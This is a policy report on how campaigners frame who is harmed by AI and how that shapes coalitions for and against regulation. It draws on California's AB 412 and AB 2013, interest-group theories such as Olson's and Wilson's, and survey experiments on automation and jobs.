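# How the framing of who is harmed shapes coalitions for and against AI regulation

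## What it means to say who is harmed by AI

Trade unions, companies, charities and governments all campaign over the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), and most make some claim about who stands to lose. Campaigners for tighter rules have named illustrators, drivers, teachers, children, all workers and humanity as a whole. Their opponents often say the rules themselves would harm start-ups and small firms. The choice of whom to name matters because few organisations can pass or stop a law alone, and an organisation is more likely to join a campaign that names its own members among those harmed. Whether naming a few people or many works better is an open question.

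### Frames, coalitions and how to observe them

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some facts over others. This report is mainly about how frames answer the question "who is harmed?" The harmed group is the people a message presents as losing from AI or from its regulation. In a narrow frame, this group is one occupation, age group or place, such as artists, children or the neighbours of a data centre. In a broad frame, it is a whole class of people, such as all rights holders, all workers, all citizens or humanity.

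Anyone can identify a frame by reading bills, letters and press releases and noting who appears as the loser. In August 2026 California legislators stopped AB 412, a bill on AI and copyright. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, announced the result in a release that Targeted News Service carried, under a headline about "Sparing Startups and Taxpayers Billions". Whether or not the bill would have cost billions, the headline frames one narrow group and one very broad one as the losers and leaves out the large developers that the bill also covered.

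A coalition consists of separate organisations that act together on a policy while keeping their own aims. The usual evidence is a joint letter or a list of supporters. California's legislature prints such lists in its bill analyses, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) has 34 organisational entries in support and 37 against. Both totals include duplicates. The Los Angeles County Business Federation appears twice among the opponents, once under its nickname, and a local union of art directors appears twice among the supporters. A shared list also does not prove joint action, since some opponents signed a common letter and others wrote their own. More than 23,000 individuals backed AB 412, and over 10,000 signed a British petition for a similar rule, Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, but none of them committed an organisation by doing so.

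Votes are even less direct evidence, because a legislator may support a bill for reasons that no signatory shares. Votes can also mislead. LegiScan's *CA AB412* records a 7–0 committee vote on 3 August 2026, but that vote placed the bill on the "suspense file", where the committee sets aside costly bills. CalMatters' *AB 412* shows that the committee held it there ten days later.

A durable coalition is one whose members still act together on the next bill, or after some of them have been offered what they wanted. The first part of this definition can be tested by comparing the supporters of AB 412 with those of an earlier bill, AB 2013, which became law in 2024. Both concern training data, the text, images and sound from which an AI model learns. A California State Assembly analysis lists the Concept Art Association and the campaign group Transparency Coalition among the supporters of AB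 2013. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined them in a letter to the governor, as the Transparency Coalition (2024) reported. All three also supported AB 412. Two privacy groups, Oakland Privacy and Secure Justice, backed AB 2013 but do not appear on the later list. The Authors Guild co-sponsored AB 412 in 2025, according to a second California State Assembly analysis, but is missing from the June 2026 list of supporters. It may have changed its mind, or it may not have sent in a letter that year, so a missing name is only weak evidence of a disagreement.

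The second half of the test requires a concession. AB 412's author accepted exemptions for universities and government research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the exemptions but continued to oppose the bill, which suggests that the concession failed to win over at least one opponent.

### One rule stated four ways

The June 2026 version of AB 412 set out a duty for AI developers to disclose their training data. The owner of a work registered with the US Copyright Office could ask a developer whether the work had been used to train a model. The developer then had 30 days to search its records and reply with a list. Each further day of delay counted as a separate violation, and the owner could sue for the greater of $1,000 or actual damages for each one. The bill did not cover models trained only on licensed, public or self-owned material.

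Campaigners can first present this as a rule for illustrators. The Concept Art Association did this when it told the committee that thousands of illustrators had found their entire output in training sets, without consent, credit or payment. The committee's staff added that an unknown artist who suspects copying can find out only by filing a lawsuit he or she cannot afford. People with the same grievance have an obvious reason to join, and most of the listed supporters come from neighbouring trades, including voice actors, photographers, animators, musicians and screenwriters. Unions also have a reason, since one of their own occupations might be next, and the state's labour federation signed. A privacy group or a parents' association would probably sympathise but spend its limited time on other issues.

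Advocates can also argue for the rule on behalf of all rights holders, which brings in people with far more money. The DMLA, a trade association for image licensing, wrote *Support AB 412* (2025) on behalf of members that include individual photographers, major licensing companies, news agencies and AI developers. This mix is a problem for the frame because a large copyright owner can already afford to sue, may prefer to sell licences privately, and may use AI in its own business. No trade body for the film studios or the record labels appears among AB 412's supporters. The frame also repels groups that distrust strong copyright. Creative Commons, Public Knowledge and Library Futures all opposed the bill.

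The opponents defined this class of rights holders most broadly. The CalChamber (2025) letter, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, pointed out that copyright arises the moment someone records an original work, without registration. On that reading, almost anyone who has written a comment on a web page is a rights holder. The opponents wanted to show how many people might sue. The 2026 version, which is limited to registered works, answers part of the objection.

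In a third version, the people harmed are all citizens whose data developers use, and everyone who must decide whether to trust the result. AB 2013 came close. Its Assembly analysis presented disclosure as a way for Californians to make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy and use, and the duty to disclose was general. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), developers had to post documentation on their websites, including high-level summaries of their datasets. Privacy groups have a stake in such a rule that they don't have in a copyright rule, which is consistent with the support of Oakland Privacy and Secure Justice. Consumer groups might follow. The weakness of this version is that no one's livelihood depends on it. The Assembly analysis lists only five supporting organisations, and one of them is a local Democratic club.

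The fourth way of stating the same duty is as a burden on small companies. The CalChamber coalition told the committee that the costs of AB 412 would fall disproportionately on smaller AI companies and start-ups. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, warned of record-keeping costs and "ruinous legal liability" in its *Startup News Digest 06/26/26* (2026). Mullin (2026), writing for EFF in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, argued that the rule would entrench the biggest companies, because large firms would hire lawyers and compliance staff and independent and open-source developers could not. Groups that worry about corporate power can accept that argument, and so can trade bodies whose members include the biggest companies. Local chambers of commerce, TechNet and EFF were all on the same list. Unions and artists' groups had little reason to join them, though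 an illustrator who builds small AI tools might sympathize with both sides.

### How many people a frame names, and how many organisations stand behind it

The four versions make it easier to separate the size of the harmed group, meaning the number of people a frame names, from the breadth of the coalition, meaning the number and variety of organisations that will act on that frame. People often confuse the two, but in the Californian lists the frame that named more people did not attract more organisations. The bill presented for all Californians had five organisations behind it at the time of its Assembly analysis, while the bill presented for artists and copyright owners had more than thirty. One explanation, from theories of interest groups, is that people with a large personal stake organise more easily than people with a small one.

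The votes went the other way. AB 2013 passed the Assembly 75–0 and the Senate 38–0, according to the Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*. AB 412 passed the Assembly 45–16 but never reached the Senate floor. A long list of supporters evidently does not guarantee easy passage, particularly when it provokes an equally long list of opponents.

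Children are the clearest case of a narrowly defined group with wide backing. They don't vote, sign letters or employ lobbyists, so any coalition on their behalf consists of other people. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed three bills on children's online safety on 10 September 2026. A bill against dismissals decided solely by automated systems, which the labour federation sponsored and CalChamber opposed, had to wait until the 30 September deadline. One of the children's laws, on companion chatbots, was also the only measure of the session that created a new right for injured people to sue.

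The agreement extends beyond California. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that both Republican-led and Democratic-led states have limited how chatbots deal with children, and that the White House exempted child protection from its threats against state AI laws. In Europe, a 2026 revision added restrictions on AI-generated child sexual abuse material while delaying and simplifying other rules, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. This evidence concerns lawmakers, who may agree for separate reasons and without any alliance, but they have reached no comparable consensus about illustrators.

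One plausible explanation is that harm to children offends even people who have no stake in it. Parents, teachers, doctors and churches can all defend children as part of their existing aims, and hardly anyone wants to be seen opposing them. Illustrators also have sympathisers, but some of their customers would like cheaper pictures.

### Where regulation stands in late 2026

The United States has no general federal law on AI. Dozens of bills are before both chambers of Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but the states have done most of the legislating, on chatbots, employers' use of AI and catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. President Trump responded in December 2025 with an order to challenge burdensome state laws, and his administration has urged Congress to preempt state laws with a federal one. Smith (2026), in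 *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections, though a federal standard may follow. The European Union has a single comprehensive law. Most of its rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed those for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The United Kingdom has no equivalent. Its government wants to lead on the safety of advanced AI but cannot agree on how far the rules should go, as Breese (2026) reported in October in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. That month ministers proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights'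 *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found gaps in the protection that existing British law provides.

### What the evidence can show

This uneven picture helps explain why most of the evidence on frames and coalitions is American. The fifty state legislatures regularly produce separate bills, each with its own supporters, opponents and votes, and some legislatures publish lists of who supported and opposed each bill. The EU settled many subjects in one regulation, so there are fewer separate contests to compare. No British government has yet put forward its own general AI bill for a coalition to form around. American researchers also run a large share of the survey experiments. Some of their findings may depend on American conditions, such as two evenly matched parties and an ongoing dispute between the federal government and the states, so British or German campaigners should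 apply them with caution.

The kinds of evidence are also useful for different questions. Theories of interest groups and social movements predict who will organise and why, but they need to be tested against cases. Opinion polls measure how many people share a worry. In Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), a survey of 2,840 registered voters, 57 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI significantly and 78 per cent expected AI to raise unemployment. But only 28 per cent gave the government primary responsibility for AI safety, while 43 per cent chose the companies. Such majorities do not show which bill people want, let alone who will write a letter about it.

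A survey experiment can go further by showing different texts to randomly chosen respondents and comparing their answers. Any difference larger than chance must come from the wording. But respondents usually read one message with nobody arguing back, answer within minutes, and don't speak for an organisation. Studies that record whether people sign a petition, donate or contact a politician are closer to real politics, but they still deal mostly with individuals.

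Only the history of campaigns shows organisations joining, bargaining and leaving. Campaigns over earlier technologies are old enough for a historian to see whether an alliance outlived its first victory. The AI campaigns of 2023 to 2026 are more relevant but too recent to show much about whether alliances last. Neither group offers a controlled comparison. AB 2013 and AB 412, for example, differed in their frames, but they also differed in what they demanded. AB 2013 called for a general summary on a website, while AB 412 called for a search for particular works on request, with damages for delay. CalChamber and TechNet asked only for amendments to AB 2013 but opposed AB 412 outright. The unanimous votes for AB 2013 in 2024 may have had more to do with how little it required than with how broad a group it was said to protect.

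## What theories of interest groups and movements predict

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups with large stakes organise and large groups with small stakes mostly don't. It remains the main theoretical argument for a narrow frame. Olson would have expected AB 412, the copyright bill, to attract more organisations than AB 2013, the general disclosure bill. Some theorists expect broad claims to do better, because they draw in bystanders or seem more legitimate to legislators. Others think the size of the harmed group matters less than whether the public likes its members and can see who hurt them. These writers had tariffs, car safety and trade talks in mind, so applying their theories to AI takes some interpretation.

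### Small groups with large stakes

Olson's argument concerns collective goods, which benefit every member of a group, including those who did nothing to obtain them. For example, every property owner wants a tax rebate for property owners, but each would rather the others paid for the lobbying. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", which holds that self-interested people contribute nothing unless their group is quite small or they face coercion or a special incentive.

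Suppose a rule on AI is worth $100 million in total to those it protects, and they all have equal stakes. If they are 1,000 firms, each gains $100,000. If they are 100 million citizens, each gains one dollar. Olson's test for whether anyone will act compares a member's share of the gain with the cost of getting it. A member profits from paying for the whole campaign alone if it costs less than that share, which is $100,000 for a firm and one dollar for a citizen.

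A small campaign might cost $50,000, which makes C/V one two-thousandth. A firm's fraction of the benefit is one thousandth, so any single firm could pay the entire bill and finish $50,000 ahead. A citizen's fraction is one hundred-millionth, which is 50,000 times too small to justify paying for the campaign alone. At a more realistic cost of $1 million, no firm would act alone, but eleven firms could split the bill and still gain about $9,000 each. Eleven firms can meet in one room to arrange this, whereas 1.1 million citizens would have to cooperate to gain nine cents each.

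The example makes cooperation look a little easier than it would be. The other 989 firms would get the rule without paying, and each of the eleven would prefer to be one of them. Olson used a thousand equal firms as an example of an industry too fragmented to hold up its own prices. Lobbying is easier to fund when firms differ in size. If one company accounts for a fifth of the industry, it has $20 million at stake and will pay the $1 million by itself, while its smaller rivals benefit without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. For AI, it implies that the largest developers would pay for most of the lobbying against a costly rule, even when the campaign names start-ups as the harmed group.

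A diffuse interest, meaning small stakes spread over many people, can be politically weak even when the total benefit is large. OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a pollution rule that costs ten companies $8 million each and brings every American an average benefit of $10. The public gains about $3.4 billion and the companies lose $80 million, yet the companies are likely to lobby much harder because their interest is concentrated, meaning that a few of them hold large stakes.

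Olson also explained when a group welcomes new members. Firms that restrict output to keep prices high want fewer competitors, because each new seller takes a share of a fixed market. Lobbying groups usually want more members, since one person's enjoyment of a law doesn't reduce another's. For example, photographers lose nothing if musicians also gain the right to know whether a developer used their work. But each trade added to a compensation fund of fixed size would shrink the others' payments. The same narrow frame could therefore support a coalition that welcomes new members or one that resists them, depending on the remedy.

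According to a review in *Political Science Quarterly*, Olson thought that large groups can organise, though critics sometimes take him to have said otherwise. He thought such groups needed something besides the shared goal, such as benefits reserved for members, or ideology and social ties. For example, a union that offers legal advice to its members can also lobby for them. A coalition built on harm to all citizens would therefore depend on organisations that already exist for other reasons, such as the privacy groups behind AB 2013.

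### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their benefits fall on a few people or many, and whether their costs do. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation*, lists his names for the four combinations. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) gives a fuller account of the politics Wilson expected from each.

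| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | Expected politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | Open conflict, a search for allies, repeated renegotiation |
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | Beneficiaries keep the issue quiet and influence the regulator |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Politicians campaign against a named wrongdoer |
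| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | Little group activity, so general ideology may decide |

AB 412 fits the first row. Copyright owners would have gained, AI developers would have borne the burden, and both sides recruited allies. The entrepreneurial row is more relevant to the choice of frame. Gustavsson explains that politicians can easily win publicity when a rule helps the whole public but burdens one industry. Their proposals usually attack an "evil", personified where possible in a company or a victim. They also have little reason to compromise, because a bill that accommodates the industry loses its moral appeal. So a rule that protects everybody may need to be framed around a single victim to pass.

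Wilson's scheme depends on knowing where costs and benefits will fall. DeLong relays Peter Schuck's objection that in many disputes nobody knows this. AI is an obvious example, since economists still disagree about which occupations will lose work. Gustavsson adds that the answer also depends on the baseline. One example is preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws. It takes protection away from the public compared with the state laws already in force, but not compared with having no AI rules.

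*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on interest groups, goes further and drops Wilson's distinction. It argues that the spread of costs is itself a product of politics, and sorts disputes by which sides have organised. An advocate who is losing one kind of contest can try to turn it into another, which the chapter calls "judo politics". The headline about sparing start-ups and taxpayers billions can be read this way. If taxpayers would pay for AB 412, the artists look like a client group benefiting at public expense.

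### Bodily harm and a short chain of causes

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink also emphasized specific victims in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), their study of international campaigns. They argued that two kinds of issue suit campaigning networks best: denial of legal equality of opportunity, and bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short and clear chain of causes leads to someone responsible. The boycott of Nestlé over infant formula was based on such a chain: the company promoted bottle feeding to poor mothers, the mothers mixed the powder with unsafe water, and babies died. Poverty kills more children, but it has no single culprit for campaigners to confront.

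Harms from AI vary a great deal on this measure. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide is close to the ideal case, because the victim is a child, a transcript records what the chatbot said, and there is a company that can be blamed. Biased hiring software harms people who may never learn that a program rejected them. The causal chain is longer still for unemployment caused by AI, since an employer can blame the economy. An AI catastrophe would do enormous bodily harm, but it lies in the future and experts dispute how it would come about. The teaching chapter on interest groups gives future victims of gun violence as an example of a poorly organised group, because they don't yet know who they are. The same applies to future victims of an AI disaster.

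### Widening the conflict

E. E. Schattschneider gave the classic argument for breadth in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), eight years before Olson's book. He reasoned that any third person who joins a conflict between two parties changes the balance, so the stronger party prefers to keep the matter private, while the weaker one has every reason to call for help. He described lobbying as an appeal to public authority by the losers of a private conflict, who find their situation intolerable.

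He also listed the ideas people use to keep a conflict small, such as free enterprise, privacy, economy and local control, and the universal ideas they use to enlarge it, such as justice, equality and free speech. An illustrator who cannot get an answer from a developer has a private dispute over payment. But if she argues that companies should not take anyone's work without consent, writers and privacy advocates have a reason to care. The same reasoning predicts that developers who keep losing in state legislatures will try to move the argument to Congress, where the participants are different.

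Schattschneider did not think widening happened by itself. *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs*, a Knowledge Problem post on the history of the idea, quotes his earlier book on the tariff, which found that the interests for and against were roughly equal in theory, but that the pressure on Congress was extremely unbalanced because the opposition was negligible. He and Olson agree on this imbalance but differ over what the losers can do about it.

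Enlarging a conflict also carries a risk. Schattschneider thought the greatest danger to any cause came from a bigger, unrelated conflict that takes the public's attention. A campaign that moves from illustrators' pay to the future of humanity may gain supporters but neglect the illustrators. He presented these ideas as a point of view, which he said could not be proved, so they need restating before anyone can test them.

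*Strength in Numbers* (Trumbull, 2012), which compares policy towards consumers, retailers, credit, medicines and farming in several countries, offers more recent support for broad frames. According to the publisher's summary, Trumbull found that diffuse interests often win. He thinks their main difficulty is legitimation, or persuading legislators that their aims deserve more respect than industry's. Activists, companies and regulators solve this by forming "legitimacy coalitions" around an account of the public interest, usually wider access to goods or protection from harm. In a debate on AI, supporters of regulation can speak of protection, and opponents can promise cheap medical advice and tutoring for everyone.

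The *Political Science Quarterly* reviewer accepted that diffuse interests win more often than a simple economic model suggests, but objected that Trumbull had confused Olson's theory with a separate one, in which industries capture their regulators. Olson explained whether people organise, while Trumbull mainly explains whose claims succeed, so both could be right about AB 2013, which had few organised supporters and passed both houses unanimously.

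A broad movement can also fail completely. The Occupy Wall Street protesters of 2011 claimed to speak for 99 per cent of Americans. According to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, some members drafted workable demands, but others rejected them because they thought making feasible demands legitimised the system, and the movement had no effect on policy. The chapter argues that politicians ignore the unorganised, with one exception. They may act for the general public if they expect voters to become angry and to know whom to blame.

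### What the public thinks of the group

The theories so far distinguish groups such as "artists", "start-ups" and "children" only by their number and stakes. Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram's "Social Construction of Target Populations" (1993) adds public image, and sorts the groups that policies affect by image and political power. Strong groups with a good image, such as veterans and small business, receive generous benefits and few burdens. Strong groups with a bad image, which in the paper include the rich and big unions, receive benefits quietly and burdens publicly. Officials praise weak groups with a good image, such as children and disabled people, but underfund programmes for them. Weak groups with a bad image mostly receive punishment.

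Schneider and Ingram's theory explains several choices that numbers alone do not. Opponents of regulation name start-ups as the harmed group because small businesses have power and public sympathy, while the largest developers have power but a poor reputation. Similarly, a labour federation has reason to talk about workers more than about unions. The theory would also predict that naming children as the harmed group makes a law easy to pass but leaves it weak. California's 2026 law on companion chatbots partly contradicts this prediction, because it lets injured people sue. But a right to sue costs the state much less than a well-staffed regulator, so the law may still fit the pattern.

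A frame must also supply a cause. Deborah Stone's "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (1989) classifies explanations of harm by whether someone acted on purpose and whether that person intended the result. If neither is true, the harm is an accident and nobody is to blame. If both are true, it is a wrong. The two intermediate cases are side effects, where someone acted deliberately without intending the damage, and mechanical causes, where a machine or a person following orders carries out someone else's will. Much argument over AI is about which explanation applies. A developer may call a model's harmful answer an unforeseen side effect, while a parent says that the company knew of the risk and released the model anyway.

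Stone observed that such stories can create alliances between people who had nothing in common until they discovered that the same agent had harmed them. An illustrator and the parent of a harmed teenager do not share an occupation or age group, but both may blame the same few companies. On this view, a coalition grows when several narrow groups share an opponent, without anyone having to invent a broader group that includes them all.

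### Joining groups together

"Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation" (1986), by David Snow and colleagues, defines frame bridging as linking two or more frames that are ideologically compatible but have no organisational connection. For example, a shared concern with consent could link artists who object to the use of their drawings without permission and privacy groups that object to the use of personal data without permission, and neither would have to change its views. The paper distinguishes this from frame extension, in which a movement adds issues that matter to potential recruits but are marginal to itself. Extension can bring in more people, but Robert Benford and Snow's 2000 review noted that it also causes disputes about ideological purity and turf.

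Organisations have practical reasons to form alliances despite such quarrels, since they have limited staff and money and a joint letter takes little of either. But they also have members and donors to satisfy, and an embarrassing partner could damage their reputations. A Cato Institute review of research by Baumgartner and colleagues on lobbying in Washington reports that interests rarely lobby alone and often join unlikely partners. The researchers also found little relation between money and policy outcomes. If Olson is read as saying that the richer side wins, this finding is evidence against that claim.

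Unlikely partners can strengthen a campaign. The Fox School of Business' *Beyond coal* summarises Todd Schifeling and colleagues' study of American electricity companies from 2008 to 2015. Workers and communities tied to coal plants slowed closures, much as Olson would predict for people with concentrated stakes. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, sped up closures. For-profit companies were generally less responsive to the activists, but closed more coal units when the campaign's aims matched those of consumer advocates, who already had influence with the companies. In this account, the number of people named as victims of coal mattered less than which influential groups wanted the same outcome.

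Margaret Levi and Gillian Murphy's "Coalitions of Contention" (2006), about the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, distinguishes event-based coalitions from enduring ones. Organisations form an event-based coalition for a particular protest or lobbying effort and can leave when it ends. Members of an enduring coalition must commit resources and agree on how to make decisions, share information and settle disputes. Their argument implies that a good slogan can bring together an event-based coalition but is not enough to produce an enduring one.

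The advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier proposed in 1988 and later developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith, emphasizes belief. They divided beliefs into three layers. The deepest are general values, such as the weight a person gives to liberty against equality. Next come beliefs about a whole field of policy, including how serious its main problem is and what causes it. The outermost layer concerns details, such as a deadline or a budget, which people give up first. They expected allies and opponents to stay the same for a decade or so when the dispute is about the middle layer. Shared interests hold a coalition together less reliably, since an opponent can satisfy one member and leave the others with nothing.

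The framework predicts that some AI alliances will be fragile. AI safety advocates mainly fear loss of control and catastrophe, while AI ethics advocates mainly worry about discrimination, surveillance, labour conditions and corporate power. Both may agree that developers should have to test their models. But if they disagree about the main problem, their agreement on testing lies in the outer layer, where it is easiest to lose.

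### Five predictions about AI

These theories overlap, and none of their authors made forecasts about AI regulation. The following predictions are inferences from the theories, and each is followed by the evidence that would count against it.

1. Large individual stakes will produce more organised support than large numbers of people. Among bills that demand similar things, a bill presented on behalf of an occupation should have a longer and more active list of supporters than one presented for all citizens. Supporters of the citizens' bill should mostly be organisations founded for other purposes. Olson's theory would look weak if citizens with no special stake in AI founded and paid for new organisations that lasted for years.

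2. Physical or psychological harm to children from an identifiable product will unite organisations and legislators who agree on little else, whereas harms with long or hidden chains of causes will not. Keck and Sikkink would be wrong if laws against biased hiring software or mass dismissals attracted equally mixed support. Schneider and Ingram's further claim, that officials will give children more praise than resources, fails if the new laws come with well-funded enforcement.

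3. The losing side will broaden its frame. After a defeat, an organisation that spoke for one trade should speak more often of all workers, communities or humanity, and organisations from outside the trade should join it. This follows from Schattschneider. It is false if winners broaden their frames just as often, or if the broader message brings no new allies.

4. A carve-out, meaning an exception written into a law or proposal for a named group or subject, will break up coalitions that rest on interests and leave those that rest on beliefs mostly intact. The test is to compare who campaigns before and after a concession. A group that wins an exemption or a licensing deal and still appears on the next joint letter would be evidence against the prediction, unless its members also shared a belief about the whole field. Frequent departures among organisations with the same beliefs would count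 against the advocacy coalition framework.

5. Campaigns that connect several narrow groups to one responsible party will attract a wider range of organisations than campaigns that speak for humanity in general, but most of these alliances will end with the vote or event that prompted them. Those that survive should have staff, money and agreed ways of taking decisions. The prediction fails if a general appeal to humanity gathers an equally varied list, or if loosely organised alliances regularly return intact for the next bill.

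## Experiments that name the workers at risk

Political scientists were running experiments on automation and jobs well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Most are survey experiments in which respondents read about workers who may lose out, and most of the effects have been small. The date of each survey matters, because a respondent in 2022 probably thought of factory robots, while one in 2026 may well think of office software. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs 2026) cites early evidence that AI exposes non-routine mental work to automation as well as routine work. Results from before 2025 are best read as a record of what people thought at the time.

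### Protected workers against the cost to everyone

Kuo and Gallego (2023), in *Public Support for technology regulation*, compared arguments about workers with arguments about the economy. In March and April 2023 they surveyed about 3,500 people in each of Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and Poland. Everyone gave an opinion on six policies. A control group read only the policies. A second group also read about whom each policy could protect, a third about what it could cost, and a fourth about both. Each person saw the same kind of argument for all six policies, to reduce the risk that one kind would influence responses to another.

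| Policy | Whom it could protect | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give unions or workers more say over new technology at work | Workers in threatened jobs, such as older and less educated people | Growth and national competitiveness |
| Make it harder for firms to adopt technology that cuts pay or jobs | The same workers | Growth and national competitiveness |
| Tax and regulate firms whose software or robots do their workers' tasks | Translators, accountants and sales staff | Higher prices for these services |
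| Regulate digital monitoring at work | Workers in the companies concerned | Poorer service for customers |
| Regulate platforms such as Uber and Airbnb more strongly | Workers there or in competing sectors | Higher prices for consumers |
| Tax large internet retailers such as Amazon | Smaller businesses that compete with them | Higher prices online |

Naming the people a policy would protect raised support slightly, but naming the cost lowered it by more. When respondents read both arguments, the two effects added up and support fell overall. The pattern was very similar in all five countries. Kuo and Gallego concluded that sociotropic concern, or concern for the country or society as a whole, changes opinions more than concern for the people who lose out.

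This result isn't clear evidence that broad frames work better, because the narrow argument always supported regulation and the broad one always opposed it. Nobody read that a policy would protect all citizens, or that it would ruin one small trade. The control group could also guess who would benefit, since four of the six policies mention workers, jobs or what people do at work in their basic wording. The costs were less obvious, so the sentence about them probably gave respondents more new information.

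Because the effects add up, the worker argument raises support by the same amount even when the opponents' argument is stronger. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 per cent support a policy, the worker argument adds two points and the cost argument subtracts five. Support falls to 55 per cent if only the opponents speak and to 57 per cent if both sides do, so the worker argument recovers only part of the loss.

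For *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo surveyed large samples in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2024. The subjects included data privacy, misinformation, security, discrimination and the replacement of workers. Gallego and Kuo tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and ways to regulate it without the government. All three kinds could change support in most of the countries, but in most policy areas arguments about costs lowered support the most. The Californian headline about sparing taxpayers billions used the same type of argument.

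### Someone else's job or the respondent's own

Olson's theory starts from the people with the most to lose, but opinion surveys often fail to identify them. Kuo and Gallego expected workers in jobs exposed to automation to favour regulation more than others, but occupation, age, education and place of residence did not clearly predict support. Telling exposed workers whom a policy would protect had no clear extra effect on them either. Respondents who felt at risk were somewhat more supportive, which suggests that many people in exposed jobs either don't know they are exposed or don't think of regulation as a remedy. Olson wrote about who pays for a campaign rather than who approves of it, but workers who see no threat are unlikely to approve of a campaign or pay for it.

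Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tested self-interest more directly. Some respondents read about the effect of technology on routine, repetitive work, others read about its effect on white-collar work that involves thinking, and a placebo group read neither. Heinrich and Witko expected both texts to raise support for regulation, and the text about a reader's own type of work to raise it most. The texts had only modest effects on average, but they had strong effects of the expected kind among respondents who knew more about technology.

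People may respond to a threat only when they can picture it. If so, the same texts might work better in 2026, after ordinary people have used AI for several more years. But Heinrich and Witko could randomly assign only the texts, not how much people knew about technology. People who know a lot about technology may also differ in education, income or the news they follow, and any of these could explain why they reacted more.

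In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh gave some workers in a representative sample of the US workforce an estimate of how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation. The estimates changed the levels of taxation and government handouts workers preferred and their willingness to join a union. Intending to join a union is closer to organised action than approving of a policy, though many people who intend to join something never do.

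Workers in that study read about different occupations. A union can easily tailor its messages the same way because it knows its members' occupations. A national campaign can't do this as easily because it addresses everyone at once, and bus drivers learn nothing about their own work from an advertisement about illustrators.

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested the effect of using AI rather than reading about it. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three work tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complex text. The other 537 did the tasks without it.

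Those who used ChatGPT were no more afraid for their own jobs. They also liked AI better and were less likely to support government limits on it. Yet they gave more support to progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues think that users expected to benefit personally but worried about what would happen to other people. The researchers' registered predictions, that using AI would make people more fearful and more negative about it, were both wrong. They had not registered the sociotropic explanation in advance, so it still needs a test designed for it.

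Respondents' support for social policy rose, perhaps out of concern for other workers, while their support for limiting the technology fell. Whatever the reason, a coalition for unemployment insurance and retraining might recruit these respondents more easily than a coalition for rules on AI developers.

### Layoffs without a wrongdoer

People may feel sorry for displaced workers without thinking that anyone did wrong. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, surveyed 2,977 Americans in August and September 2022. Respondents read a newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer that was restructuring and laying off a fifth of its workforce. One version gave no reason, while the other explained that machines would take over part of production. Comparing the two allowed Ladreit to separate the reaction to automation from the reaction to job losses in general.

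Mentioning the machines made no difference, on average, to support for government intervention. About three quarters of the sample supported retraining and financial help for displaced workers whether or not they had read about the machines. Ladreit designed the survey to detect a shift of 0.13 standard deviations, so a large effect is unlikely, but a very small one could have gone unnoticed. She found two likely reasons for the result. People who read about the machines were more inclined to think the firm was justified, and they became more anxious about American jobs in general but not about their own. People may therefore find it easier to believe that other people's jobs are at risk than that their own are, which is a reason to name an occupation that most of the audience does not work in.

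Spanish respondents reacted in much the same way in *Automation versus openness*. In the first experiment, people read about a firm that replaced its domestic workforce with either foreign workers or robots. They were more likely to want the government to stop the firm when the replacements were foreign workers. The second experiment described pairs of unemployed people and asked which should receive a payment similar to a basic income. Respondents considered a person who had lost a job to technology as deserving as one who had lost it to offshoring or bad management.

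Stone's distinction between accidents and wrongs helps explain these results. Offshoring has visible beneficiaries and a manager who chose to move the work. Automation involves a choice too, but people apparently regard it as the normal course of business. A campaign that names an occupation at risk from AI therefore gives the public a victim but no one to blame. In Wilson's terms, it lacks the "evil" that politicians need in order to campaign against an industry.

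Illustrators may do better than these experiments suggest. In the dispute over AB 412, they complained that developers had used their drawings without consent or payment, which is something a particular company did to a particular person. Ladreit and the Spanish researchers tested job losses, which are a weaker accusation. Drivers who lose work to self-driving vehicles have no similar complaint to add.

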